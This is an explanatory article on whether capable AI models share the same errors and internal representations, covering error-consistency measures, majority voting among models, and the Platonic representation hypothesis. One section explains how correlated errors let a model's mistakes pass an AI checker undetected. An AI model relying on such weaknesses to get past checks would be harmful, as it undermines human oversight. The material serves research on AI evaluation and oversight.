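# Do capable AI models converge on the same errors, or only on the same right answers?

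## Two separate claims about how models converge

Convergence is the tendency of separately built AI models to become more alike as they improve. Some convergence is unavoidable, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will give nearly all the same answers. Researchers have also asked whether better models become more alike in their internal workings, and whether their remaining mistakes become the same. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, and from language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

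### Basic terms

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from a large number of examples rather than following rules written by developers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Researchers then test the model on a set of items, each of which is a question or image with a recorded correct answer, called its label. Labels can be wrong, so a correct answer can be marked as a mistake. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. A model's residual errors are the mistakes it still makes at its current accuracy. For example, a model with 95 percent accuracy on a test of 1,000 items has 50 residual errors.

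Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers from the input. A list computed before the model answers is called a representation of that input. It is like a point on a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where inputs that the model treats as similar lie close together. The readout is the last step, which turns the representation into an answer. In an image classifier, the readout typically gives every category a score, and the model answers with the highest-scoring category.

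### What each claim asserts

Representational convergence is the claim that better models arrange the same inputs in more similar ways internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for a strong version of it. The raw numbers inside two models are not directly comparable. One model may use longer lists of numbers than the other, or the two representations may be identical except that one is rotated by 90 degrees, an example from the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Many measures therefore compare which inputs lie near each other in each model. The claim gains support if these arrangements match more closely among strong models than among weak ones, across different developers and designs, and loses support if they match no more closely. A rise confined to models from one developer would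 support only a much narrower claim, since such models often share training data or a parent model.

Error convergence is the claim that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike than their accuracies alone would make them. Evidence supports the claim if pairs of models share more of their errors than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and this excess grows as accuracy rises. A flat or shrinking excess counts against it. A large overlap measured once, on one generation of models, shows that the models share errors, but showing convergence requires comparing weaker and stronger models.

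*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) separates the two claims by citing the work on converging representations and then asking, "Does this also lead to more similar mistakes?" Similar representations don't logically require similar mistakes. Suppose two classifiers represent animal photographs identically, but their readouts draw the border between "wolf" and "husky" in different places. They will give different answers for every animal between the two borders. Systems can also reach the same answers by different processes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always produce the same output.

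Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give clearly different answers, and their readouts cannot account for the difference, then their representations must differ at some layer. Similar answers do not show whether the representations are similar.

### Why plain agreement settles neither

The simplest way to compare two models is to give them the same questions and count their identical answers. When both models are accurate, a high count is mostly evidence of accuracy rather than convergence.

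Take two models that are each 95 percent accurate on 1,000 items. Each is wrong on 50. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is 100 items at the very most, so they must agree on at least 900. That is 90 percent agreement, however unlike their mistakes are. The general rule, which Klabunde and colleagues set out, is that disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates or fall below the difference between them. Within those limits, quite different patterns of error are possible:

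| How the 50 errors of each model fall | Items both get wrong | Items with identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| On entirely different items | 0 | 900 |
| Independently of each other | 2 or 3 | 902 to 905 |
| On the same 50 items, with different wrong answers each time | 50 | 950 |
| On the same 50 items, with the same wrong answer each time | 50 | 1,000 |

Even a count well above the minimum is hard to interpret. Two models would also reach 950 identical answers if they shared only 25 errors, half as many as before, and gave the same wrong answer on each.

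The minimum possible agreement also rises with accuracy. It is 60 percent for two models that are each 80 percent accurate, 90 percent when both are 95 percent accurate, and 98 percent when both are 99 percent accurate. Agreement would therefore rise as models improved even if their remaining errors were becoming less alike, so a rising agreement rate is nearly useless as evidence that errors are converging.

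Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. Geirhos and colleagues compare the observed overlap with what two independent models of the same accuracies would produce by chance. That chance overlap can be substantial. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models will agree on at least 81 percent of items if both are 90 percent accurate, and on at least 25 percent if both are 50 percent accurate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead look only at items that both models get wrong. If an item has three wrong options and each model picks one at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time, and any agreement above that rate needs explaining.

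Agreement between two models' outputs is even weaker evidence that their internal representations are similar. Models can reach identical outputs "through distinct internal paths" (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*), so comparing their representations requires examining them directly.

### Three strengths of the error claim

"The models make the same mistakes" can mean a good deal or rather little. Consider an invented item:

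> A bus drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the whole trip?
> (A) 45 km/h  (B) 40 km/h  (C) 50 km/h  (D) 30 km/h

The answer is 40, because the bus spends twice as long on the slow leg as on the fast one. The tempting wrong answer is 45, the midpoint of the two speeds.

In the weakest sense, two models make the same mistake when they both get an item wrong, even if one answers 45 and the other 50. The measure that Geirhos and colleagues use records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it detects overlap only in this sense. Such overlap shows that the same items are difficult for both models, which may be due as much to the items as to the models.

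The stronger claim is that the models give the same wrong answer, here 45 from both. Kim and colleagues mean this when they ask how often models "converge on the same wrong answer". How much this adds to failing on the same item depends on the format. A true-or-false item has only one wrong answer, so two models that both fail must give the same one. A match carries more information when there are four options, and more still when the answer is an open number. Matches on multiple-choice items are harder to interpret, though, because the question writer may have included an option like 45 because people fall for it.

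The strongest claim is that both models fail for the same reason, say because both averaged the two speeds. Two answers of 45 do not establish this, since one model may have averaged the speeds while the other was unsure and chose the first option out of habit. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists position habits and memorised rules of thumb among the ways models can agree without being right. Distinguishing these cases requires altered versions of the question. If 45 is moved to the last place, the model that averages will choose (D), while the model with the position habit will still choose (A). Another option is to change the speeds to 20 and 60, so that the right answer is 30 and averaging gives 40.

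The difference matters in practice because a shared reason for an error predicts new shared failures. Two models that both average speeds will fail together on the next question of this type, whereas two that arrived at 45 by different routes may well give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues point out that error records alone cannot prove that models use similar strategies, because similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for them.

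Shared errors could have several causes. Similar representations may lead to similar mistakes, and some items may be hard for any model. Wrong labels or faulty grading may cause accurate models to lose marks on the same items. Models may also have learned the same dataset artifacts (accidental regularities that a model can use in place of the intended skill), or they may share training data, designs or a parent model.

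### What depends on the answer

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, but this works only where the two models' errors differ. Gorbett and colleagues give the arithmetic for two models that judge whether claims are true. Suppose one wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of false claims get past both, and the weaker model catches nine in ten of the better model's errors by disagreeing. If the error rates are the same but the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, 5 percent of false claims get past both, and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors.

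Convergence on the same wrong answer matters most here. When a model and its checker both answer 45 to the bus question, nothing alerts a person to the error. If the checker answers 50 instead, it is also wrong, but the disagreement shows the person that something is off.

Majority voting among models also depends on their errors being independent. The usual justification for it is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if each voter is right more often than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where errors were not independent. The study gave 15 language models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.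 A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority vote's poor performance to correlated errors. The vote's loss to the best single model is weak evidence for that, since weaker models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are unrelated. It is better to compare the vote with what independent models would achieve. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 independent models at that level would be right roughly 98 percent of the time. The weakness of individual models cannot explain why the actual vote fell so far short of that.

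Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar shortfall in a panel of nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By a standard statistical formula, the nine carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with Kohli's figure of 99.99 percent for independent voters. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings, because each label records the majority view of 100 people, and people were split on many items.

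Voting does work in other settings. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model produce 12 candidate solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's own most frequent answer was right 36.7 percent of the time, and the answer favoured by a panel of four different models was right 56.7 percent of the time. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel gained only 2.6 points, too little to rule out chance. Liu's explanation is that wrong answers scatter in competition mathematics, so the right one gets the most votes, while in science the models more often share a misconception. The format probably contributes too, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while the science questions have four options, which leaves wrong answers little room to scatter.

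If every model gets an item wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the accuracy of a vote, or of a router (a program that sends each question to one chosen model), therefore cannot exceed the share of items that at least one model gets right. On the Colombian questions, that share was 98.4 percent, but the vote scored 14 points lower. On most of the items the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted.

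## How agreement in error is measured

Suppose two language models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options. A gets 900 right and B gets 800 right. On 60 questions both are wrong, and on 36 of those 60 they choose the same wrong option. The other counts follow:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

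Researchers have several ways to turn such counts into a single figure for how similar the two models' errors are. These methods differ in what counts as agreement and in how much of it is attributed to chance. For A and B, the resulting figures range from 0.25 to 0.82.

### From observed overlap to error consistency

The simplest measure is the observed overlap (c_obs), the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong. Here it is (760 + 60)/1,000, or 0.82. Nearly all of that comes from items both models got right, so observed overlap rises with accuracy, as plain agreement does.

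Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap expected of two independent models. Independent means that knowing whether one model got an item right gives no clue to whether the other did. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, such models are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected overlap is the sum:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For A and B this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the observed overlap is 0.08 higher than chance. Error consistency (κ) expresses that excess as a share of the distance between chance and complete overlap:

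κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

For A and B, κ is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. Independent models would average 0, and models that fail on exactly the same items would score 1. A negative value means that the models share fewer failures than chance would produce. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how much two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to records of right and wrong answers. In their simulations of independent pairs, κ did not change with the expected overlap, as a correction for accuracy should ensure.

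Independent models with these accuracies would both fail on about 20 questions, whereas A and B both fail on 60. They also both succeed on 760 questions rather than 720, but this is not additional evidence, because with the accuracies fixed, each extra shared failure means one extra shared success.

### κ as a rate of copying

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an intuitive way to interpret κ. They imagine that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of items and answers independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.31 corresponds to copying on 31% of items.

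Let s be the share of items that are copied. The two records always match on copied items and match at the chance rate on the others, so c_obs = s + (1 − s)c_exp. Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = s. This copying model is only a way to interpret κ, and a value of 0.31 does not mean that anything was actually copied.

With unequal accuracies, κ is the copied share multiplied by a factor f. If p is the accuracy of the model that serves as the source, then:

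f = (1 − p² − (1 − p)²)/(1 − c_exp)

This factor depends on which model is the source. If B copies from A, f is 0.69 and the copied share is 0.44. If A copies from B, f is 1.23 and the share is 0.25. Both accounts fit the same table of counts, so κ does not directly give the rate of copying when the models differ in accuracy. However, f is always 1 if the source is right on exactly half the items. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models and people on items that people get right about half the time.

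### Where κ misleads

B makes 200 errors and A makes only 100, so B must get at least 100 questions wrong that A gets right. In general, the observed overlap cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the accuracies. For A and B that limit is 0.90, which caps κ at 0.16/0.26, or 0.62. They would reach this cap if B failed every question that A failed. Their actual κ is 0.31, half the cap.

This cap can produce a false impression of convergence. Suppose a 90 percent accurate model is compared with weaker models that each get wrong everything it gets wrong. κ is 0.29 when the weaker model is 60 percent accurate, 0.62 at 80 percent, and 0.95 at 89 percent. It rises only because the gap in accuracy narrows. If the strong models in a study are closer to one another in accuracy than the weak ones are, κ can be higher among the strong models for that reason alone.

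The cap also matters when models are compared with people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, studied a benchmark that rewards image classifiers both for accuracy and for making the same errors as people. A classifier can reach the highest possible κ with people only if it is roughly as accurate as they are, so it cannot maximize both scores. Wolff and colleagues had to compute which combinations of the two scores were attainable before they could tell how much classifiers could still improve.

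κ is also unstable when accuracy is very high, because 1 − c_exp is then tiny. Two models that are each 99 percent accurate on 1,000 items have 10 errors apiece, and each error they share adds 0.10 to κ. For A and B, one more shared error would add less than 0.01. If one model makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other, as Klein and colleagues prove, and if neither makes any, the formula divides zero by zero. This is a serious limitation for the question of convergence, since the most capable models are the ones of most interest and also the ones with the fewest errors to compare.

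κ also varies by chance with the choice of items. To estimate this variation, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. A computer draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculates κ for that draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. For A and B, the interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.38.

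Smaller tests give wider intervals. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials (a trial is one response to one item). When trials were few and accuracy was near-perfect, the estimates were also too low, because in many of the random draws one of the models made no errors, which gave a κ of 0. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy of around 75 percent, and no more than 90. When they reanalysed published comparisons of vision models with people, many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable.

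The claim that errors converge is about a difference between κ values, which is harder to establish than a single value. If two pairs of models had independent estimates, each with an interval as wide as the one for A and B, a difference of less than about 0.1 could easily be chance. Averaging over hundreds of pairs narrows the uncertainty, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because they share models and usually items.

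### Counting identical wrong answers

κ would still be 0.31 if A and B had chosen different wrong options on all 60 of their shared failures. The same-wrong-answer rate, which Kim and colleagues use, fills this gap. It is the number of identical wrong answers divided by the number of items that both models get wrong, here 36/60, or 60 percent.

If two models both miss a question with k options, they will pick the same wrong answer by chance 1/(k − 1) of the time, or 33 percent with four options. When the number of options varies across a test, the chance rate is the average of 1/(k − 1) over its questions. One of the test sets that Kim and colleagues used has questions with 3 to 10 options, mostly 10, so its chance rate is only 12.7 percent.

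The chance rate is accurate only if all wrong options are equally attractive, and they rarely are. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts 70 percent of wrong answers, another 20 percent and the last 10 percent. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will match 54 percent of the time when both are wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). A and B's 60 percent is only slightly higher. An option may be tempting because the models share a weakness or because it would mislead almost anyone, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

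The rate is also calculated from few items. With 60 shared failures, a rate of 60 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 48 to 72 percent. Two very accurate models might share only five failures, in which case one answer changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The rate doesn't measure how often the models fail together. It is 60 percent whether they give the same wrong answer on 36 of 60 shared failures or on three of five.

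Agreement rates are hard to compare between weak and strong models because each pair's rate is calculated only on the items that pair gets wrong. Stronger models get fewer items wrong, and the items left are probably unusual. If those items have especially tempting wrong options or are mislabelled, the rate will rise as models improve, even if the models' behaviour on any given item has not become more alike.

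### CAPA

Goel and colleagues combine the two ideas in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA, or κp). It keeps the form of κ but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also account for how confident the models are.

CAPA is easiest to follow in the version without probabilities, where A and B agree when they choose the same option. They do so on 760 + 36 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.796. Independent models would both be right on 72 percent of questions and both be wrong on 2 percent. If wrong answers were spread evenly, a third of the shared failures would match, so the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.0067 = 0.7267. CAPA is then (0.796 − 0.7267)/(1 − 0.7267), or 0.25. This is lower than κ because CAPA, unlike κ, does not count the 24 shared failures with different answers as agreement.

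The full version uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with probabilities of 49 and 51 percent on a two-option question, in opposite orders, give opposite answers although they hardly differ. Models at 99 and 51 percent on the same option give the same answer although they differ a good deal. CAPA therefore uses the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

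observed agreement = the average over items of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options of an item. For the expected agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and k the number of options:

expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × the average over items of 1/(k − 1)

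CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The formula for expected agreement divides the probability of a wrong answer evenly among the wrong options because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. This means "B" has no general popularity to estimate, unlike a category such as "dog" in image classification.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 90 and 80 percent, and the other gives it 70 and 60 percent. Both models favor the first option, which is right on one question and wrong on the other, so they succeed and fail together and κ is 1. Random draws from their probabilities would match 61 percent of the time, against 50.5 percent expected by chance, so CAPA is 0.21.

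They regard this as a gain in precision, since κ ignores the difference in confidence. But it also means that CAPA can change when no answer does. Suppose that A and B keep all their answers but put 85 percent on the chosen option and 5 percent on each of the others. CAPA falls from 0.25 to 0.10. In an extreme case, two copies of the same model get a CAPA of 0 if they put 70 percent on the right option of every four-option question and 10 percent on each wrong one. A rise in CAPA among better models could therefore come partly from greater confidence. Measures that ignore probabilities can be used to check this, and Goel and colleagues report that the alternatives they tried show trends consistent with CAPA's.

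Two models can have a positive CAPA without giving the same wrong answers. If A and B had never matched on their 60 shared failures, the version of CAPA without probabilities would still be 0.12, because they are right together more often than expected by chance. Their same-wrong-answer rate would be zero, so both measures are worth reporting.

On two-option questions, CAPA without probabilities is identical to κ. For open questions with almost unlimited possible answers, Goel and colleagues set the chance of a matching wrong answer to zero, which leaves p₁p₂ as the expected agreement. For more than two models, they average the observed and expected agreement each over all pairs, then apply the formula.

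### Error correlation and the limits on joint failure

For someone who uses one model to check another, the most important quantity is how often both fail. Gorbett and colleagues write it in terms of the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the error correlation (ρ). This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' records when each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0:

joint error rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

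For A and B, e₁ is 0.10 and e₂ is 0.20. If their errors were independent, the joint error rate would be 0.02. The actual rate is 0.06 and the square root in the denominator is 0.12, so ρ is 0.04/0.12, or 0.33. Like κ, ρ does not distinguish between matching and different wrong answers. Both measure the same excess of shared failures on slightly different scales, and they are equal when the two models have the same accuracy.

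The formula separates how often two models fail together from how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose A and B both improve to 95 percent accuracy while ρ stays at 0.33. Their joint error rate drops from 6 percent to 1.8 percent. If ρ doubled as they improved, the joint error rate would still fall, to 3.4 percent. Joint failures can therefore become rarer while errors become more correlated, so a falling joint error rate is not evidence against error convergence.

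The error rates alone also set limits on joint failure:

max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(e₁, e₂)

The upper limit on how often two models both fail is the error rate of the better model. The lower limit is above zero only when their error rates add up to more than 100 percent. If one model is wrong on 70 percent of items and another on 50 percent, they must both be wrong on at least 20 percent. For A and B, the limits are 0 and 100 questions. We would expect both to be wrong on 20 questions if their errors were independent. They are both wrong on 60, which is halfway between 20 and the upper limit.

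Gorbett and colleagues calculate this position by dividing ρ by the largest value that the error rates permit. For A and B, this gives 0.33/0.67, or 0.5, and dividing κ by its maximum of 0.62 gives the same result. The adjustment removes the effect of unequal accuracies, but it gives a pair the maximum score of 1 whenever the weaker model fails on everything the better one fails on, even if the weaker model makes many more errors.

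Chen also warns against confusing two correlations that ρ can stand for. Statisticians often treat a right-or-wrong record as the result of a hidden continuous score, where the model fails if its score falls below a threshold. The correlation between two models' hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, can be much higher than the correlation between their right-or-wrong records. For A and B, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.6, while the correlation between the records is 0.33. Both are correct, but a formula that requires one will give badly wrong results with the other.

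### The all-wrong rate

Panels and voting schemes use more than two models, and they are limited by the all-wrong rate (β), the share of items on which every model in the pool fails. For A and B alone, β is their joint error rate of 6 percent, but no pairwise measure can determine it for three or more models.

Chen proves this with an example that needs only three models. Each is wrong on half of the items, and every pair is independent, so any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. These facts leave open how often all three fail. The table shows three ways to arrange the errors over 1,000 items, two of them from Chen's proof and one with all three models fully independent:

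| Models that are wrong on an item | Errors fall in twos | Fully independent | Errors fall singly or all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| Exactly one (each model equally often) | 0 | 375 | 750 |
| Exactly two (each pair equally often) | 750 | 375 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 125 | 250 |

In the left-hand arrangement, each model shares 250 of its 500 errors with one of the other models and the remaining 250 with the other. In the right-hand arrangement, each model fails alone on 250 items and with both others on 250. In both arrangements, any two models are both wrong on 250 items, the number expected if their errors were independent. κ and ρ are 0 for every pair in all three columns, but β is 0, 12.5 or 25 percent, depending on the column. Pairwise figures show how often A and B fail together, but not whether C fails on the same items.

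β does not settle how well a vote will do either. If the items have two options, a majority vote is right whenever at most one model is wrong. That is 25 percent of the time in the left-hand arrangement, where β is 0, and 75 percent in the right-hand one, where β is highest.

A more realistic case shows why the gap between pairwise figures and β matters for large pools. Chen considers items of two kinds: a share π that every model gets wrong, and the rest, on which each model errs independently at a rate a. With m models, the all-wrong rate is

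β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

If π is 5 percent and a is 10 percent, β is 5.95 percent for two models and never drops below 5 percent, however many models join the pool. A common statistical model, in which all errors depend on one shared, normally distributed factor, can be tuned to reproduce the same figures for pairs. But Chen proves that its predicted β falls towards zero as the pool grows. Two pools can therefore have identical pairwise figures even though only one has a fixed share of items that no model can solve.

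The choice of correlation also affects these predictions. Chen applied the shared-factor model to 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.16 percent with the ordinary correlation and 2.1 percent with the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correct input. The observed rate was 5.2 percent, more than 30 times the first prediction and about 2.5 times the second, so most of the first discrepancy, measured as a ratio, came from using the wrong correlation.

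β has to be compared between pools of the same size, since adding a model can lower it but never raise it. It also depends on the format. Ten models that guess independently among four options will all be wrong on 5.6 percent of items, and 67 such models will almost never all be wrong, even if none of them knows any of the answers. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test is thus weak evidence that some model in a large pool has the required knowledge. The counts tend to be small, too. Chen's 5.2 percent represents 17 problems, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

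### Which measure fits which claim

The measures bear on different strengths of the claim that models make the same mistakes:

| Measure | Value for A and B | Value if independent | What a high value supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed overlap | 0.82 | 0.74 | Nothing until compared with chance |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.31 | 0 | Failure on the same items |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.33 | 0 | Failure on the same items |
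| All-wrong rate (β) | 6% | 2% | Failure on the same items by a whole pool |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 60% | 33% | The same wrong answer |
| CAPA without probabilities | 0.25 | 0 | A mixture of both |

κ or ρ is enough to support the weakest claim, that two models fail on the same items, if the models have similar accuracies or the analysis accounts for the cap. A claim about a whole panel requires measuring β directly.

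The same-wrong-answer rate most directly tests the stronger claim, that models give the same wrong answer. CAPA has the advantage of using all the items, not only the shared failures, but a change in CAPA may come from shared failures, matching answers or confidence. For either claim, a rise from weaker to stronger models is evidence of convergence only if it exceeds what changes in accuracy gaps, confidence or the set of remaining errors would produce.

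None of these measures can establish the strongest claim, that models fail for the same reason. Testing that claim requires altered questions, like the changed versions of the bus question. Models that fail for the same reason should change their answers on the same questions, and κ can measure this if it is calculated from whether each answer changed instead of whether it was right.

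## Whether internal representations converge as models improve

Researchers cannot directly compare the raw numbers inside two models, so they test for representational convergence by comparing which inputs each model places near each other.

### Comparing neighbours

The most common measure in this debate is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which compares two models. For each input, list the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it in each model, then take the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs, and runs from 0 (no neighbours shared) to 1 (all neighbours shared).

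Here is an invented case with five photographs and k = 2. Model A represents each photograph with one number, and model B uses two:

| Photograph | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | wolf, cat | (0, 0) | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | husky, cat | (5, 0) | truck, car | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | wolf, husky | (1, 0) | husky, wolf | 2 |
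| Car | 10 | truck, cat | (5, 3) | truck, wolf | 1 |
| Truck | 12 | car, cat | (6, 1) | wolf, car | 1 |

Six of the ten places match, so the score is 0.6. The models differ most on the wolf. B groups it with the vehicles, perhaps because all three photographs show snow.

Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly above chance. Most studies use about 1,000 inputs and k = 10, which lowers the chance level to about 0.01.

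The same method can compare a vision model with a language model if each image has a caption. The vision model receives the images and the language model receives the captions. The score then measures whether images that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

The neighbour score ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it ignores every input beyond the first k. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes in all of this. For each model, it starts from a table of the similarity between every two inputs and subtracts the row and column averages. It then measures how well the two tables, K and L, match:

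CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA also runs from 0 to 1. Researchers call it a global measure because it covers all pairs of inputs, and call the neighbour score local.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The present debate began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model could recover the same world from either.

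Huh and colleagues work this out mathematically for an idealised case. Some training methods make two observations similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance. The similarity of observations a and b is then, up to a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures would occur together at the same rates as the matching sentences. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities between events. Real captions don't meet this condition, because they leave out most of what a picture shows.

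The paper suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that must handle many tasks. If there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size. The experiments measure how similar models are but do not separate these causes.

Huh and colleagues tested whether more competent models resemble one another more closely. They grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 image tasks each did well on, then calculated neighbour scores within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. The more competent groups had higher scores, and Huh and colleagues concluded that strong models resemble one another while weak models vary more. Earlier researchers had called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while every unhappy family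 is unhappy in its own way.

The result fits the hypothesis, but the study does not fully separate competence from training data. Sixty of the 78 models used one of two related architectures and learned by similar methods from different image collections, many of them synthetic. The weak models may have differed from one another partly because their training images were so different.

The more surprising experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score, 0.16, was about 16 times the chance level, but it means the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours.

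Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference. They also warned that images and text carry different information, that robotics shows less convergence so far, and that specialised systems may not converge at all. Some of the similarity could come from researchers' shared preferences and hardware. The choice of measure also mattered, since their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend.

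### How width and depth inflate the scores

A similarity score can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, the length of the list of numbers in a representation. Any two unrelated numbers will correlate slightly in a limited sample. CKA adds up these accidental correlations, and wider representations contain more of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA when inputs are paired at random:

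chance CKA = √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.10 if both models have 100 effective dimensions and 0.29 if both have 300. The neighbour score expected by chance does not depend on width.

The second is depth. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. By chance alone, the highest of 1,600 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

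Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a calibration procedure:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Pool the real result with the shuffled ones, and take the value that marks off the top 5 percent as the threshold τ.
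5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ) if the real score is above τ, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose CKA with a vision model is 0.30 for a small language model and 0.40 for a large one, and the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.25 respectively. The calibrated scores are then 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent rise disappears.

The procedure gave a similar result on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, leaving a much weaker trend. The neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Distances among close neighbours did not match across models.

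Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. This hypothesis follows from the Platonic one, because models that agree on all distances between inputs must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

### Scale or distance

Unlike the neighbour score, the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on distances or other numerical values. To learn which of these two differences mattered, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, needed a global measure that does not depend on such values. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

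For the five photographs, model A's tree has the links husky–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–truck. Model B's tree has husky–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–truck and truck–car. The trees share two of their four links (wolf–cat and car–truck), so the overlap is 0.5.

You et al. calculated this overlap for 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated it in the same way. It generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across pairs was 0.968. They then gave less weight to shared neighbours or tree links whose relative distances differed between the two models. When a 10 percent difference removed about 60 percent of the weight, the average neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the average tree score fell to 35 percent.

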